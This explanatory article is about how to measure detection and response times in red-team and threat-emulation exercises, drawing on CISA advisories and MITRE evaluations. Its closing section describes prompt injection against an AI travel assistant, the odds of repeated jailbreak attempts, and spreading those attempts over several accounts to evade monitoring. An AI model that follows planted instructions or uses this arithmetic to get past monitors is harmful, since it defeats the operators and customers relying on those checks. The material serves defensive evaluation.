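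Calculating any of these times requires records from both the red team and the defenders. The red team knows when it acted and, provided it tries all its remaining backdoors, when its last access stopped working. The defenders know when they saw an alert and how they interpreted it. TrustedSec observes that some clients don't want to share this evidence with the testers, often because one internal team is testing another without its knowledge, and that the times are then often lost.

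### Early use at the Pentagon and Microsoft

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was asking for such times by August 2014. Its *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) required testers of new military systems to record a minimum set of data, including how long defenders took to detect each intrusion, privilege escalation and exploitation, and how long they took to mitigate those they detected. Testers also had to record how defenders made each detection, and how long it took to restore any military capability that the attack had damaged.

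One exercise therefore produces several detection times, which are more informative than a single figure because defenders may notice the first compromised laptop within an hour and never find the second. Separate times also describe repeated break-in attempts better. If a SOC recognises a phishing email on Monday but misses a different one on Thursday, it detected the first attempt quickly but hasn't detected the intrusion that followed the second.

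Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), published in November, announced a white paper on how the company's red teams attack its cloud services. The announcement described these attacks as a way to test detection and response and to "accurately measure readiness and impacts of real-world attacks".

John Walton, a security manager for Microsoft's Office 365, described the measures in more detail at a conference in Sydney. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reports that he called the red team's measure, a kind of time to objective, "mean time to pwnage", from hacker slang for taking control of a system. The blue team aimed to reduce the mean time to detection and recovery. After an exercise, Walton compared the red team's list of what it had attacked with the blue team's list of what it had found. He then checked how long detection, containment and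 repair had taken, and when the blue team had worked out how the red team got in.

Recovery ends later than mitigation, because a company may have shut an attacker out and still have systems to rebuild. Walton wanted recovery to take hours, or days at most. He warned that attackers notice when defenders respond, and may then plant more backdoors or leave and come back later. This is a reason to time containment separately, because an early but partial response can alert the attacker before the defenders finish.

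### Detection that comes too late

In the invented test, the analyst recognised the attack at hour 9, three hours before the red team achieved its goal of copying the records. Containment came at hour 14, two hours after the copying. A report that gave only the time to detect would make the defence look successful.

Defenders stop an attacker in time only if

time to detect + time to mitigate < time to objective

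Here the left side is 9 + 5 = 14 hours and the right side is 12. The company could have saved the records by recognising or containing the attack more than two hours faster, or by slowing the red team down, for example with an extra login check on the server. The result would have been just as bad if the goal had been to encrypt the company's files instead of copying them. Some other goals give the defenders more time. A red team that needs to watch payments for a week before it can alter one convincingly may achieve nothing if the defenders contain it on the sixth day.

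Time to containment has to be compared with time to objective within each exercise. Suppose defenders contain two red teams after 10 hours each, but one needed 8 hours to reach its goal and the other would have needed 40. The average time to objective is 24 hours, well above the 10-hour containment time, even though the first team had already succeeded. It is safer to count the exercises in which defenders contained the red team before it reached its goal.

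In the example, nobody would normally observe the 40 hours, because the defenders stopped that red team at hour 10. The client learns only that the red team needed more than 10 hours. If the client averages time to objective over only the red teams that succeeded, it leaves out the ones its defenders stopped, and its network will look easier to attack than it is.

### Five exercises, one of them undetected

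Detection times have the same difficulty, but its effect is more flattering to the defenders. A company runs five adversary simulations, each lasting up to 480 hours, or 20 days. Its defenders detect the first four after 2, 5, 9 and 30 hours. They still haven't detected the fifth when that simulation ends.

The simplest calculation uses the four known times:

(2 + 5 + 9 + 30) ÷ 4 = 11.5 hours

This average covers only the attacks that the company detected, so it would be the same if the company had missed fifty more. A reader could easily mistake it for the average time an attacker goes unnoticed.

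Statisticians call the fifth result a censored observation, because its exact value is unknown but is known to be greater than 480 hours. Medical survival studies often have data of this kind, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Leaving out those patients would remove the longest survival times and make the disease look deadlier than it is. In the same way, leaving out the undetected red team makes the defenders look faster than they are.

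Keeping the fifth exercise in doesn't require anyone to guess when the defenders would have noticed it. The median, the middle value when the results are in order, is 9 hours:

2, 5, **9**, 30, more than 480

Whether the true fifth value is 500 hours or five years, the middle one stays the same. The mean does depend on it, so the company can only state a minimum:

(2 + 5 + 9 + 30 + 480) ÷ 5 = 105.2 hours

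The true mean is at least 105 hours, about nine times the mean of the four detected attacks. If the defenders would never have noticed the fifth attack, there is no finite mean. But 105.2 hours is exactly how long the red teams went undetected on average within the first 480 hours. A company can compare that figure from year to year if it always uses the same time limit.

Dropping undetected attacks from the average can even make an improvement look like a decline. If the defenders get slightly better and catch the fifth red team at hour 400, the mean of the detected attacks rises from 11.5 hours to (46 + 400) ÷ 5 = 89.2 hours, because it now includes a slow detection. If the fifth exercise is counted both before and after the change, the mean within 480 hours falls from 105.2 to 89.2, which correctly reflects the improvement.

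The median hides the worst case. A board that hears "9 hours" may not realise that one red team in five stayed hidden for 20 days. For such a small set, the clearest report is probably the full list, followed by a statement that the defenders detected four of the five red teams within 30 hours and had not detected the fifth by hour 480. The list also suggests that running the fifth exercise longer might not have helped, since the defenders detected nothing in its last 450 hours. Perhaps that red team worked where the company had no sensors, but one case isn't enough to tell.

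### Exercises that end early

The five exercises were easy to put in order because the only undetected one ran the longest, but real tests may stop at different times. If the control group had halted the third exercise at hour 7 because of a real attack elsewhere in the company, its detection time would be "more than 7 hours". It could then belong anywhere in the order after the exercises detected within 7 hours.

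The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for the same purpose, deals with this by multiplying the chances of staying hidden at each detection. At hour 2, one of five red teams is caught, so 4/5 remain hidden. At hour 5, one of the remaining four is caught, leaving 4/5 × 3/4 = 60%. The third exercise then drops out at hour 7 without a detection. Two are still running at hour 30, when the defenders catch one:

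4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%

The estimated share of exercises in which the red team is still hidden first falls below half at hour 30, so the median time to detect is now 30 hours. Changing one result moved the median from 9 hours to 30, which shows how unreliable an estimate from five exercises can be. The calculation still uses the fact that the red team hid for at least 7 hours in the third exercise, without inventing a detection.

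This method assumes that the reason for stopping has nothing to do with how soon the defenders would have noticed the red team. That is plausible if an unrelated emergency ended the exercise, but less plausible if the team stopped because it had reached its goal, since a team may succeed quickly because it is good at hiding. The report should record such an exercise as a goal reached without detection, because treating it only as a test that ended early would understate the defenders' failure.

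### How little a few successes prove

A company that has detected three red teams in three exercises might conclude that it rarely misses an attack. The data allow a much worse conclusion. If *m* is the chance of missing an attack of this kind, the chance of detecting three in a row is (1 − *m*)³, assuming that the exercises are alike and independent. The largest miss rate that would still produce three detections at least 5% of the time comes from

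(1 − *m*)³ = 0.05

which gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. In other words, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 63%. The defenders may well be much better than that, but three successes can't rule out that they miss more attacks than they catch.

More exercises reduce the bound slowly. Ten detections in ten exercises lower it to 26%, and it takes 59 in a row to bring it below 5%. A financial firm that tests once every three years, the minimum frequency under the EU's rules, would need more than 170 years to run that many exercises.

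In the set of five, one miss gives an observed miss rate of 20%, with a 95% upper bound of about 66%. The median is also uncertain. If the exercises are independent, each has an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The range from the shortest to the longest result is therefore a 94% confidence interval for the true median, and it runs from 2 hours to beyond 480. If next year's median is 6 hours, the company has no good evidence that it improved.

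Counting every intrusion within an exercise, as DOT&E requires, gives more data points, but they are not fully independent. Intrusions by the same red team reflect its habits, and defenders who recognise the first will probably start looking for the others.

Exercises also differ in difficulty. Adobe tries to account for this with "Red Team Levels", which rate each stage of an attack from 1 to 5 according to the exploit, tools and skill it needed. A break-in might score 1 if it used a simple public exploit and 5 if it used a complex, previously unknown flaw. A SOC that takes 9 hours to detect a level 5 attack may be better than one that takes 5 hours to detect a level 1 attack.

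The ratings help, but they depend partly on how long the red team took to achieve its objective, which in turn depends partly on the defenders. If a company's new controls double that time, the attack may receive a higher difficulty score, and some of the company's improvement will look like a harder test. To compare years, testers could rate the attack by its tools and methods alone and report the time separately.

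### The same clocks in threat emulation

Threat emulation can easily produce many timings, but they often don't show how quickly defenders would detect or stop a real attack. Suppose a company tells its SOC that the red team will start the OilRig plan at ten o'clock. The analysts watch their screens, and one of them calls out the alert two minutes after the red team plants the web shell. The monitoring software spent most of that time recording the file, sending the record to a central server, matching it against a rule and displaying the result. On an ordinary night, the same alert might go unread until morning.

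When the start time is known and staff have been warned, time to detect and time to mitigate mostly measure the speed of tools and procedures. That speed limits how quickly the SOC can detect and mitigate an attack. If an alert takes 40 minutes to appear while everyone is waiting for it, hiring more analysts won't bring detection below 40 minutes, and the company needs to find out why the alert is late. A timed drill may also show that isolating a server takes an hour because the analyst on duty lacks permission.

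Orchilles recommends comparing these times with the "1-10-60 rule" of Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security firm CrowdStrike. The rule allows one minute to detect an intrusion automatically, ten minutes to investigate it, and sixty to remove the intruder and clean up. A SOC that misses these targets in a drill is unlikely to meet them in a surprise attack. Meeting them in a drill is weaker evidence of how the SOC would perform in a surprise attack, because analysts can investigate an alert much more easily when they already know it is part of an attack.

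Time to objective changes meaning more drastically. When Orchilles emulated the ransomware Maze in a purple team exercise, the emulation reached its goal on three machines in 6, 9 and 17 minutes. The malware contacted the red team's server for new commands every five seconds, without the random pauses that would help it hide. He notes that the times would differ in a red-team engagement. The times from the exercise show how fast the script ran, and a tester could lengthen them by changing one setting.

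Time to mitigate cannot be measured in some emulations. In its 2024 tests of monitoring companies, MITRE did not tell participants which attackers it would imitate, and it forbade them to block the attack or repair the damage, so Palo Alto Networks, a participant, could only recommend what the customer should do.

A no-notice emulation measures how people behave much more closely. Time to detect is then measured as it is in a simulation, but time to mitigate may still make the defenders look faster than they are. In the invented test, the SOC isolated the laptop at hour 11. A script that could run only from the laptop would have stopped then, giving a time to mitigate of two hours. Because the red team switched to the server, the time to mitigate was five hours.

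As with coverage, rerunning the same script shows whether a fix worked, for instance whether an alert now takes 5 minutes instead of 40. Microsoft similarly compares the signals its recurring automated attacks produce with the responses it expects. NVISO uses time to detection, time to eradication and time to objectives for covert red-team exercises, and counts of prevented, detected and logged techniques for purple teaming.

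### Help from the control group

A red team may spend much of a test trying to get in. DOT&E (2016) notes that starting without access or credentials can reduce the effective length of a test, and advises testers to get credentials from administrators or extend the schedule. Either gives the defenders more of an attack to detect, but handing over a credential halfway through the test also affects the measured times.

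If a red team is stuck until the control group gives it an account at hour 110 and reaches its goal at hour 130, a time to objective of 130 hours is misleading because it combines two separate results. The client knows only that the team needed more than 110 hours without help, which is a censored result, and 20 hours once it had the account.

The Pentagon also uses white cards, which stand for simulated events. Testers issue one when a system is too fragile or too important to attack for real, or when the red team can't get in but they still want to see how the defenders react. For instance, they might give the operators a card saying that an intruder has taken over a server. DOT&E requires testers to record what each card described and when they issued it, and wants them to use cards only when necessary. Testers can still measure the defenders' response after the card, but not their detection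 time, because the defenders learned of the event from it.

Similarly, in Microsoft's Office 365 exercises, the red team deliberately triggered a response if the blue team didn't catch it within a certain period. This gives the blue team practice at responding that it would otherwise miss. But if the period is 48 hours and the company records the triggered alert as an ordinary detection, no recorded detection time can be much longer than 48 hours, however poor the defenders are. The correct entry is "undetected at 48 hours". The same applies when a red team becomes noisy on purpose near the end, or when the control group tells the analysts about the test so that it can continue.

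### Defenders who suspect a test

Staff may suspect a test despite the secrecy, because they have heard that a supplier has signed a contract or remember that the last compulsory test was three years ago. Analysts who expect a red team may check weak alerts that they would normally close, which shortens the time to detect. But if they assume that an intrusion is only the test, they may see no reason to wake a manager at night, and the time to mitigate grows.

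Walton's blue team treated every intrusion as real until it could attribute the attack to the red team. That rule protects the measurement only until attribution, so the time of attribution is worth recording. If analysts recognise an attack at hour 9 and identify the red team at hour 10, the next four hours of containment may be a poor guide to how urgently they would act against a criminal.

The control group can note when anyone first asks whether a test is under way. The debriefing is another chance to ask people when they first suspected a test, though they may not remember exactly, or may prefer to say that they took the attack seriously throughout.

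### Teams rewarded for a low average

The figures become less reliable when managers use them to judge the people who produce them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that SOC analysts judged by how many tickets they process, or how fast they close them, have an incentive to dismiss alerts as false positives. He also said that such measures come from IT service desks and work against a SOC's main purpose, according to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*. Users will usually complain if a service desk closes their request too soon, but an intruder won't tell a SOC that it has wrongly dismissed an alert.

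Time to detect is closer to what a SOC is for, but a team can also improve it artificially. If the clock stops at an alert, the team can raise alerts earlier on weaker evidence. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* explains that waiting for more context makes alerts more accurate but slower, and therefore recommends reading mean time to detect together with detection accuracy. Palo Alto Networks reports that it sent 37 email alerts during the MITRE test, while some competitors sent more than 300. A customer with 300 emails to read may learn about the attack later than one with 37, even if the first of the 300 arrived sooner.

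SentinelOne calls extremely low average times a "red flag" because they suggest that nobody analysed the alert before passing it on. It had an incentive to argue this, since its competitor CrowdStrike reported an average of four minutes in the same test. A quick notification can still be correct and useful. Settling the question would require checking how many of the early alerts were correct and whether the customer could act on them, which an average time doesn't measure.

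Dismissing alerts can still lower the reported average when the clock stops only once a person recognises an attack, although flooding the queue with alerts no longer does. Suppose that, in the five exercises, the detection at 30 hours happened because an analyst returned to a doubtful alert the next day. Under pressure to close alerts quickly, the analyst might have dismissed it on the first evening and missed that attack too. The mean for the detected attacks would then be (2 + 5 + 9) ÷ 3, or 5.3 hours, so missing a second attack would have cut the company's reported average by more than half.

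## What published exercises have measured

Organisations seldom publish the results of their red-team exercises, but CISA occasionally publishes accounts of the exercises it runs on organisations that ask to be tested. For threat emulation, the main public record is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations of security products and services.

### Two organisations attacked at the same time

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory on two adversary simulations it had run simultaneously, one against a US government organisation and the other against a water utility. CISA said it used "similar tradecraft" against both (quoted in The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). In each case the red team took full control of the Windows domain, and with it the organisation's accounts and computers. It also reached sensitive business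 systems and cloud services in both organisations, but the two sets of defenders responded very differently.

| Stage | Government organisation | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Phishing emails from an internal address lead to four workstations | Phishing emails from outside lead to three workstations |
| Alerts about the red team | Low and medium severity | Medium severity for each workstation |
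| First response | None | The SOC isolates the workstations within 2 to 20 minutes |
| Takeover of the domain | Follows from the original break-in | Follows from access that the control group restored |
| Later response | Analysts dismiss a real alert as a false positive | The SOC isolates a gateway computer and blocks a cloud account |

The red team got into the government organisation through a web application that still accepted default passwords, then used the application to send phishing emails from one of the organisation's addresses. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance blog that quotes the advisory at length, the team then took control of the domain through two poor settings. One let ordinary users add computers to the network, and the other let them request login certificates in other people's names. The team got into three sensitive business systems with passwords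 and cloud keys stored in readable files.

The red team also broke into the SOC's workstations. It recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and read the analysts' email and chat messages to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack, and found that nobody had. This is unusually good evidence, because a red team normally has to infer from the lack of a response that the defenders missed the attack.

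The government organisation's EDR software raised alerts, as Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, but no analyst recognised an attack. By the strict definition used here, the organisation detected nothing. These events are consistent with two press accounts that appear to disagree. The Hacker News' headline says the organisation "detected nothing", whereas Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) says it could have stopped the red team, because its analysts had received alerts.

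CISA found several reasons for this. Normal business activity had set off thousands of false alarms, many of them rated more severe than the alerts about the red team. The organisation ran several SOCs with different EDR products, and the staff of one could not see what another had found. Analysts had no written procedure for escalating an alert and little authority to act on their own. In one case they examined a real alert about a server used to manage the organisation's computers, but closed it as a false positive because they could not work out who owned the server or what it was for.

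At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Each time, the EDR software raised a medium-severity alert that a program had loaded an unexpected library file. The SOC isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, examined them and reinstalled their software.

According to The Hacker News, these times start when the malicious programs executed, so they leave out the time between sending the emails and the first click. They cover recognition and isolation together, so they don't measure detection or mitigation separately. The defenders completed both within 20 minutes of each foothold, before the intrusion could spread. The median of 10 minutes comes from three workstations in one phishing campaign, and after the first alert the analysts may well have been looking for the others.

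### What "fully compromised" means at the water utility

The red team's initial attack on the utility failed. To continue the test, the control group ran the red team's program on an ordinary computer, giving the team the access it would have had if the SOC had not reacted. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) points out that the domain takeover came from this restored access.

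The utility's defenders contained the attack from outside, but then failed to keep a red team with a working foothold from taking over the domain. Saying only that CISA compromised both organisations leaves out the containment. The later failure still matters because another attacker might get in without setting off the same alert.

In the second stage, the red team found a password in a readable file on the utility's computer management system. The password belonged to an account with extensive rights over a domain controller, one of the central servers that check logins. The red team used those rights to copy the secret that Windows uses to sign login tickets, so it could forge tickets and impersonate anyone on the domain. It also found a path towards the utility's operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. Along that path, it reached a gateway computer with no outgoing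 internet connection, so the red team's program could not contact its server. The SOC then isolated that computer too.

When the red team logged in to the cloud with a stolen account, it triggered an automatic alert and staff blocked the account. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the team eventually got in with another account, which had too many permissions and did not require multifactor authentication. A script that depended on the first account would not have found this route.

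The SOC's later detections may look slightly better than they would have in a fresh attack, because its analysts had just dealt with three infected workstations and had good reason to watch closely. The exercise still tested how they handled an intruder, but not how they would notice one without a recent incident to alert them.

### What the side-by-side comparison adds

An organisation may detect a red team because its defenders are good or because the attacker is weak. CISA used similar methods against two organisations at the same time, which made the second explanation much less likely. The alerts were also similar, so a lack of sensors cannot explain why the utility's analysts acted on medium-severity alerts within minutes while the government organisation's analysts ignored alerts of the same severity.

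The two attacks differed slightly, although *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, calls the methods "nearly identical". Employees at the government organisation received emails from a colleague's domain, which they were more likely to trust. This might explain why more workstations were compromised, but it does little to explain why the SOC did not respond, because the EDR alerts came after the employees had been fooled.

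CISA attributes the difference mainly to people and processes. That seems right, but the two organisations differed in several such ways. One had several SOCs that did not communicate with each other, many false alarms and analysts with little authority. The other had staff who could isolate a machine in two minutes. With only two organisations, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. Blaming false alarms in particular would require knowing how many the utility's analysts faced.

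The organisations' shared weaknesses were mostly in the cloud. Neither had applied Conditional Access, a Microsoft feature that restricts logins, to the accounts that programs use. CISA says its red team has never seen an organisation do so. Both lacked mature procedures for detecting and cancelling stolen tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in. An attacker with a valid token may still have access after the SOC has isolated the laptop it came from, so a two-minute containment time for the laptop may greatly understate how long it takes to contain the whole attack.

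These are missing safeguards and procedures, and they don't show that both SOCs overlooked the same attack step. The utility's rules flagged AzureHound, a tool for mapping cloud accounts, and an unusual number of data requests, but Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, notes that these detections came after the red team had established its access. The team could use an application with broad permissions to read every employee's mailbox from the public internet.

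### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercises begin with an unannounced simulation of a state-backed attacker and are designed to show how long an intruder could stay hidden. In July 2024, CISA published an account of an exercise that began in early 2023 at a federal civilian agency.

ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the red team took over the agency's domain and found routes into other organisations' networks. After achieving its first objectives, the team began to imitate less sophisticated attackers, hoping somebody would notice. It also left the system logs intact so that defenders could investigate afterwards. After five months, the team told the SOC that it was there.

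The time to detect was therefore more than five months, but how much more is unknown. A 12-week test, the minimum for the attack phase under EU rules, would also have ended without a detection. But the extra time let the red team try both quiet and noisy behaviour, which makes it harder to attribute the result to exceptional stealth.

One cause was the agency's handling of logs. Its defenders could see the full extent of the intrusion only by combining records from all their sources. CISA also criticised the agency's "known-bad" approach to detection, because looking for tools and traces already associated with attackers made other methods harder to notice. This supports the argument that preparing only for documented attacks leaves defenders exposed. But the agency also missed the red team when the team was trying to be noticed, so unfamiliar methods can't be the whole explanation.

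CISA (2023) describes an earlier exercise with a similar result. An organisation with a "mature cyber posture" failed to notice the red team throughout the assessment, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Login checks kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and the team ran out of time before it could reach another. If the exercise had measured only whether the red team reached its goals, the defenders would have received credit for the team's failure to reach these systems, although they had detected nothing.

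### Alerts without action, and a late recovery

In November 2024, CISA published an assessment of a critical infrastructure organisation whose result fell between the complete misses and the water utility's quick response. The organisation's EDR software caught only a few of the red team's programs. In one case it blocked a phishing attack and raised an alert, which a test that counted blocked techniques would have recorded as a success, but the defenders neither read the alert nor responded to it.

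The defenders noticed much of the red team's activity on their Linux systems only after CISA warned them, through other channels, about the weakness the red team had used to enter. They took the affected website off the public internet but left its server running. About a week later, they realised that the intruder had used the server to reach the internal network, and they declared an incident.

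The defenders did considerably better after that. Over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four of the computers it controlled. Rebuilding its position delayed the team's attempts to reach sensitive systems, though it still got into some. Eventually the red team and the control group agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the intruder and only report what they saw.

The warning ended this exercise's test of unprompted detection, so the right entry for time to detect is "undetected when warned". The following weeks are a good test of response because each side was reacting to the other.

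### One detection in five organisations

Across these four advisories, only the water utility recognised the attack without help. The resulting four-in-five miss rate is not a reliable estimate for US organisations in general. Starks notes that CISA's tests are voluntary and that the agency rarely publishes the results. An organisation may ask for a test because it takes security seriously or because it already suspects a problem. CISA chooses which cases to write about, presumably favouring those with useful lessons, and prepares the account with the organisation's cooperation.

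These choices could make the published results better or worse than average. Organisations with strong security teams may be more willing to invite CISA in, while a dramatic failure may be more useful to publish than a routine success. The five cases are better evidence of how detection fails than of how often it fails. The failure at the government organisation also resembles one during a real breach at a federal agency. CISA reported in September 2025 that nobody there had been continuously reviewing EDR alerts.

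### MITRE's tests of products and services

A round of ATT&CK Evaluations produces far more individual results than a red-team exercise. MITRE sets up a laboratory network, where each participating company installs its security product. MITRE's staff then carry out an emulation plan and examine what the product shows for every small step. In product rounds, MITRE announces in advance which attackers it will imitate, so companies can study their methods, but it has kept the attacker's identity secret in rounds for managed services, where the company's own analysts watch the network.

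In the round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, MITRE gave each small step one of five grades:

| Grade | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing relevant |
| Telemetry | A record of the activity, without a judgement that it was suspicious |
| General | A warning that something was wrong, without much explanation |
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate aim |
| Technique | The method the attacker used |

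MITRE labeled a result "delayed" if it was not available promptly, for instance because it needed further processing. The label doesn't include the length of the delay, so readers can't calculate time to detect from it. Another label marked results that appeared only after the vendor changed its product's settings during the test.

The grades can be summarized in several ways. In that round, CrowdStrike's product raised alarms for 37% of the small steps and left some record of 87% of them. MITRE publishes the individual results without naming a winner, so each company can advertise the figure it prefers.

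The managed services rounds come closer to measuring how people perform, since an analyst has to decide what to report. However, the analysts know that MITRE is testing them. Average detection times, such as SentinelOne's 47 minutes in the 2024 round, should also be considered together with the number of steps the company never reported.

In its 2025 round of product evaluations, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, and attacked cloud systems as well as company networks. Participation is voluntary here too, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which had all taken part before, stayed out. A buyer can't assume that the companies in a given round represent the market, or that an absent product would have done badly.

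### Comparing CISA's results with MITRE's

"Detected" means different things in the two sets of results. The government organisation's EDR products raised alerts about the red team, and those alerts would have earned credit in a MITRE evaluation. In CISA's exercise they did not count, because nobody acted on them. Software that scored respectably in the laboratory could therefore fail completely in use.

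The times are also hard to compare, because the attacks, the networks and the end points were all different. The water utility's 10 minutes is the median time until its own staff isolated a workstation. SentinelOne's 47 minutes is the time until an outside company sent an email, and MITRE did not allow participants to contain the attack. The shorter time therefore does not show that the utility's analysts were faster.

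Background activity also affects detection. The government organisation's analysts missed real alerts among thousands of false ones. In its 2024 product round, MITRE began including harmless activity to see which products raised false alarms. This is useful, but it can't reproduce the effects of years of badly tuned rules or a server that no one takes responsibility for.

Individual techniques offer a better basis for comparison. Paganini says that CISA's advisory gives the ATT&CK identifier for each technique the red team used, and CISA recommends that organisations test their own defences against them. For example, a company could copy login secrets from a domain controller, as the red team did, first in a laboratory with its EDR product and then without notice on the live network. If the product raises an alert only in the laboratory, its settings or sensors on the live network need attention.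 If it raises an alert in both places and nobody responds on the live network, buying a better product is unlikely to help.

ComplianceHub.Wiki recommends open purple team exercises for collecting this sort of evidence because they produce more results per hour than covert attacks. They are efficient for finding broken rules. But at the government organisation, analysts failed to act on alerts that their existing rules raised during the covert test. An analyst sitting beside the red team would probably have noticed those alerts, and an open exercise would then have missed the organisation's worst problem. A no-notice emulation could have exposed it. The blog observes that nothing CISA did required a previously unknown flaw.

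## Applying both tests to AI models and products

The networks that CISA attacked had weak passwords and badly chosen settings. An AI product can have these weaknesses too, and its model may also do what an attacker asks if the request is well worded. Both kinds of test can include the model, but testers then have to decide again what counts as detection and when to stop timing.

### The model and the product around it

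A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In a product, ordinary software connects the model to user accounts, stored data and tools, which are programs the model can operate, for example to send an email. Suppose a travel company's assistant reads customers' messages, looks up their bookings and issues refunds. A thief might be able to get money by misleading the model, stealing an employee's password or exploiting a bug in the refund software.

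Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, describe Google's AI red team, which attacks products of this kind. In their experience, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. They think a model on its own is generally an unattractive target, except to someone who wants to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

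Attackers mislead models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. An injection could reach the travel assistant in a fake hotel confirmation that an innocent customer asks it to summarise. The suspicious activity would then appear under that customer's account, and closing the account would not stop the attacker from writing to someone else.

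The defenders may also belong to two organisations. The travel company's SOC watches its own servers, while the developer that supplies the model may run abuse monitoring, in which software and staff look for people using the model for forbidden purposes. A test that warns neither organisation can show whether each assumed the other was watching.

### What a success rate leaves out

Much "AI red teaming" involves no defenders. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) sort the exercises that go by this name into types. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, to advise NIST, the US standards agency. In one type, which they compare to a penetration test, outside experts look for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI hired 50 of these experts before it released GPT-4, and they spent 10 to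 40 hours testing the model. Another type is the crowd event, such as the one at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, where about 2,200 people each had 50 minutes to make chatbots misbehave in up to 21 ways.

Testers usually report an attack success rate. If they send 1,000 forbidden requests and the model answers 30, the rate is 3%. This measures prevention, but it doesn't show whether the developer would have noticed an account sending that many forbidden requests, or how it would have responded.

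Leaving out detection matters more for models than for most software, because a model's output can vary between runs and an attacker can simply try again. Suppose that a jailbreak works 1% of the time and that each attempt is independent. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If monitoring closes the account after ten failed attempts, the chance of at least one successful jailbreak falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, although each attempt still has a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts, which raises the chance back to 63%, so the developer also needs to know whether its staff would recognize that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

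Some researchers do combine prevention and detection in one figure. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses an "evasion attack success rate", the probability that an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes a detector:

evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − share of attacks the detector flags)

The evasion rate is the share of attacks that succeed without being detected, and testers can measure it by counting those attacks. Multiplying the success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses assumes that the detector is as good at spotting attacks that work as attacks that fail. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the detector flags 90, multiplying gives an evasion rate of 2%, but all 10 misses could be among the successes, which would make the real rate 10%. With either method, "detection" here is a program's verdict on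 a prompt before it reaches the model, so the rate can't show whether a person would act on the verdict.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red-teaming cases in the AI industry and the research on them, and found significant open questions about what the term means. They consider red teaming useful but warn that offering it as a remedy for every possible risk verges on "security theater". One example would be publishing a low attack success rate as proof that a product is safe without checking what happens after the attacks that succeed.

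### Replaying catalogued attacks

Threat emulation needs a record of what attackers have done. For AI systems, the main one is ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK. ATLAS has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, updated in August 2026. That is fewer than half as many techniques as the largest part of ATT&CK. Its entries come from real attacks and from "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups, so a plan based on ATLAS may include techniques that no criminal has yet tried.

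*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter ATLAS techniques by maturity to help separate emerging threats from established ones. MITRE also now releases ATLAS updates monthly, whereas it updates ATT&CK twice a year. A project with banks, technology companies and security firms added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them about language models and AI agents, which take actions on their own.

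*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) covers incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE matched the incidents to ATLAS and charted the order of events to look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. An emulation planner with limited time could sensibly start with those techniques, because a defence that detects a chokepoint should catch many different attacks.

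The same MITRE project has begun writing emulation playbooks for AI systems. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and the scripts let a tester swap one model for another. MITRE plans to connect them to Caldera, its tool for running attacks in sequence.

For the travel assistant, a tester might send a fake customer a booking confirmation containing a planted instruction, ask the assistant to summarise it, and record what happens. The possible outcomes are the same as in a network test, except that the model may also ignore the instruction on its own. The attack then fails without any alert, and the company does not learn whether its staff would notice a successful attack.

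Because outputs vary, a tester also has to replay each attack many times. Suppose the planted instruction works in 2 of 10 runs, the company updates a filter, and the instruction then works in none of 10. If the update had done nothing and the true success rate were still 20%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance of 30 failures in a row would be about 0.1%.

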